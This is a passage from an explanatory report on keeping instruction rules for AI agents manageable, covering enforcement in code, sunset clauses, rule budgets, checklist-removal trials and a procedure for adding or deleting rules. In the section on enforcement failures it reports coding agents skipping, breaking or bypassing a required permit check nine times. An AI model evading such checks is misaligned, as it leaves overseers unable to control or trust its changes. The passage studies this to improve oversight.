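The outcome then depends on how well the script captures the rule. This script would miss "rm -fr", which does the same thing. Another example from Anthropic blocks edits to any file whose path contains ".env", a common name for files that hold passwords. It would also block edits to ".env.example", which is usually a harmless template. Because it covers only the editing tools, it would not stop a command that overwrites the password file.

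Removing a dangerous option is often safer than trying to detect its use. The refund desk's payment tool could accept only an order number and an amount, then look up the original card itself. The agent could not break R2 through that tool, however persuasive the customer was.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program should control the whole sequence of steps wherever the structure of a task is known. Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. If a model controls the sequence, it may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. Better prompts and models can make these errors rarer. A three-line loop prevents them because it visits every page once and calls the model only to write the summaries.

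Qi and colleagues built an agent this way to operate a computer, and compared it with published results for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success rose from 78.5% to 93.5% on web browser tasks, from 60.2% to 80.0% on tasks involving several programs, and from 91.7% to 100% on operating system tasks. Their agent was limited to 15 steps, while the comparison agent was allowed 100. The two systems differed in other ways besides who controlled the sequence, so the whole gain can't count as evidence for the argument. Qi and colleagues also accept that open-ended research may suit a model that chooses its own steps.

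### When enforcement fails

Enforcing a rule in code guarantees only that the check runs as written. Meiklejohn's *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026) describes a check that agents first evaded and that later approved broken work. Each proposed change to Zabriskie, an app for live music fans, had to include a permit file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to proof that the change worked. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times.

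Meiklejohn first responded by expanding AGENTS.md. The next remedy was a script that blocked any change without a permit, but somebody had to install it separately on each copy of the project, and agents focused on their task had little reason to install it. Later fixes interfered with one another. One created a new proof file on every attempt to submit work, and another rejected any attempt that left a changed file behind, so for a time nobody could submit anything.

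Eventually the permits were in order, but the app still failed. An agent added an animation that crashed almost every page once the page had loaded. The tests passed because they covered only the loading screen. The checks would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn had to bypass them to restore the app during a live concert. The eventual repair included a test for that kind of crash.

This is one developer's experience, but it shows that rule accretion can continue in software. DEC's XCON, with its thousands of coded if-then rules, had the same problem on a much larger scale. False alarms also accumulate as checks are added. If 20 independent checks each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate actions, together they block about 9.5%. With 500 legitimate refunds a month, that would hold up about 48 honest customers.

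Many rules also depend on facts that software cannot easily observe. A program can count the days since delivery, but R4 is really about whether the coat is worn. A language model could judge that from a photograph, but the rule would then depend on another model's judgement. A 30-day limit written in code would be applied consistently, but it would also turn away every customer who returned a recalled kettle after 30 days.

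### Expiry dates and limits on rules

Governments have tried to limit the accumulation of rules with sunset clauses, which end a rule or agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Thirty-five US states passed general sunset laws in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision*. Few agencies closed because of these laws, and some states later repealed them.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all 50 states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the level of regulation. It finds little evidence that reviews by legislatures or independent agencies reduce new regulation.

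*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) examines the economic effects of expiry dates for rules. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, Tennessee's output per person rose by about $3,000 relative to a weighted mix of comparable states after Tennessee adopted them. The results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive. Tennessee's law is unusually strict, because new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them.

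Laws that put expiry dates on agencies were estimated to raise output per person by 27% to 60%. That gain is implausibly large for laws that closed few agencies, so other differences between the states probably contributed. Quandt works at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on state policy. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* also stresses that expiry must be credible. An operator who spends five minutes renewing every rule gets little benefit from expiry dates.

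A rule budget limits the total instead. Under a "one-in, one-out" policy, a government commits not to increase the estimated burden of regulation, so it must offset any new cost by cutting an old one (Renda, 2022). *Regulatory offsetting in advanced democracies* (Steinebach, Hinterleitner and Fernández-i-Marín) identified 18 countries that had adopted such schemes. Britain began with one-in, one-out in 2011, required two out from 2013 and three from 2015, then dropped the policy in 2017. Australia and Denmark also abandoned theirs.

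About half of the schemes exempt some rules, often those from the European Union. Steinebach and colleagues found that governments with fewer left-wing parties were more likely to adopt a scheme, and they suggest that the schemes are partly political signals. They also call for rigorous evaluation of whether the schemes work.

Broader efforts to reduce regulation have had modest results. OECD's *Smart Regulations, Strong Business*, which covers 35 jurisdictions, reports wide agreement that earlier simplification drives only partly succeeded, and says the stock of regulation is still growing. The Netherlands, a pioneer in measuring administrative costs, aimed to cut them by 10% between 1994 and 1998 but had cut them by only about 7% by 2000.

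Measurement is a persistent difficulty, and *One-In, X-Out*, an OECD working paper, finds many problems of method and implementation. An operator who limits each file to 40 rules would face a simple version of these problems, because a rule against theft would count the same as one about greetings, and two rules joined by "and" would count as one.

### Trials that took rules away

Workplace trials offer better evidence on removing rules than most government reforms do. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) studied a German bakery chain with 145 stores and 22 in-store checklists. They asked staff how useful each checklist was and how long it took, and the firm then removed two unpopular ones in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Workers had to sign one every day to confirm that they had done things like smile at customers. They used the other to record cash,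 sold-out items and messages for the next shift.

Sales rose by 2.7%, with no measurable increase in waste, theft or bad reports from undercover shoppers. The trial raised sales by 5% in stores where regional managers had predicted success beforehand and had no effect in the others. The firm then dropped the signed list everywhere but restored the record for the next shift, which helped staff coordinate.

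Friebel and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula:

gain from removing a checklist = c + θ − mpk

Here c is the direct cost of using the checklist, mostly time, and θ is its indirect cost, such as resentment. p is the chance of an unsolved problem, k is the cost of that problem, and m is the chance that the checklist catches and solves it. The bakery's gains seem to have come more from greater trust and commitment than from saved time. Agents don't resent a checklist, so operators should not expect the same benefit. For an agent, θ would mainly be the harm a rule does to the agent's handling of other rules.

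*The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) compared three groups of ten Australian supermarkets. Two groups could drop every safety rule that the law did not require, and 19 of those 20 stores stopped using the monthly safety checklists and paperwork. Injuries that caused lost working time fell significantly only in the group whose managers also attended safety workshops, which favours combining the two measures over removing rules alone. Woolworths funded Oberg's scholarship. One year of data from ten stores is too little to show whether very rare accidents became more likely.

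A trial at a water utility supports judging each rule separately. According to the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering*, the trial concluded that the company should abandon one type of safety card and remove generic material from inductions. Work permits caused much of the clutter but still had a purpose.

### The danger of deleting a rule that seems idle

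A rule against a rare, severe failure looks useless most of the time. Suppose that R2 prevents a theft in one refund out of 1,000. The manager deletes it and watches for trouble. If refunds are independent, the chance of seeing at least one theft in n refunds is:

chance of noticing = 1 − 0.999^n

| Refunds after the deletion | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
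| 2,302 | 90% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

At 500 refunds a month, the manager would have to wait six months for a 95% chance of seeing the failure return. A first month without the failure is very weak evidence that R2 is unnecessary, because it would happen 61% of the time even if R2 were essential.

The test is harder if the rule prevents only some thefts. Suppose thefts occur once in 5,000 refunds with R2 and once in 1,000 without it. A single theft could then happen under either version. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 15,000 refunds with the rule and 15,000 without it.

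Automatic expiry can delete a useful rule just because it hasn't been needed recently. If software deletes any rule that has prevented nothing for three months, R2 has a 22% chance of being deleted in each quarter and a 64% chance within a year. A wrong deletion may also cost far more than it saves. If each theft costs $5,000 and R2 stops 80% of attempts, the mpk term in the bakery formula is 0.8 × 0.001 × $5,000, or $4 per refund, which is probably more than a line in an instruction file costs.

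Testing is far easier when a rule's recorded reason includes what triggers the failure, because the manager can then recreate that situation. Suppose one customer in 500 asks for payment to a new card, and half of those requests are attempted thefts that succeed without R2. One ordinary refund in 1,000 then results in theft. But if the manager tests only simulated thieves, and the agent pays half of them when R2 is missing, five trials give a 97% chance of at least one failure.

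### Deciding whether to add, code, merge or delete

The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence on firms and agents. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Find out whether a rule already covered the failure.** If the agent had the rule in its context, adding a similar one is unlikely to help. Make the existing rule more specific, show it when it applies, or enforce it.
2. **Recreate the failure before adding anything.** Run the case several times with and without the proposed rule, and include some ordinary cases that the rule might disrupt. If the failure was minor and doesn't return, leave the file alone.
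3. **Use code when software can see the relevant facts and a violation would be costly.** Put the check in a tool that every agent must use. Test that it measures the real outcome, log what it blocks, and give a named person a way to override it.
4. **Write a rule when the decision needs judgement.** Keep it narrow. Record the incident, the purpose and the conditions that would make it unnecessary where the next editor will see them.
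5. **Merge rules only if they share a purpose.** Rerun the incidents behind all of them afterwards, because a broader rule may lose a condition that mattered.
6. **Delete a rule when its reason has gone or code fully replaces it.** Recreate the triggering case first and keep the old text so that somebody can restore it. A person should approve the deletion of any rule against severe harm.
7. **Set dates for review, and review again after a change of model.** An expired date should prompt a decision without deleting the rule automatically.

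At the refund desk, the payment tool would enforce R2 and refer the refund to a person when the original card is closed. The tool could also enforce R3's approval limit and reject any refund larger than the price of the order. R1 would stay in the file, since the payment tool cannot stop an agent from promising money in a reply. R5 could become a timer that alerts the manager to unpaid refunds for lost parcels. R4 is the best rule to delete, but only after the warehouse starts inspecting returns and the manager has tested the worn coat case again.
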